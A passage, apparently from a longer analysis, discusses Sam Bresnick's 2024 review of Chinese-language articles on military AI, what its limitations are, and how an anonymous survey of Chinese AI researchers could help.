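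Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University came closer to this in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found that Chinese defence experts expected several technological problems to hold back their own military's use of AI. The study is older than every model in the table, and it concerns China's armed forces more than American laboratories. Like any study of published articles, it may also miss franker views in papers that only officials read. An anonymous survey of Chinese AI researchers could partly avoid this problem if enough of them trusted the anonymity.
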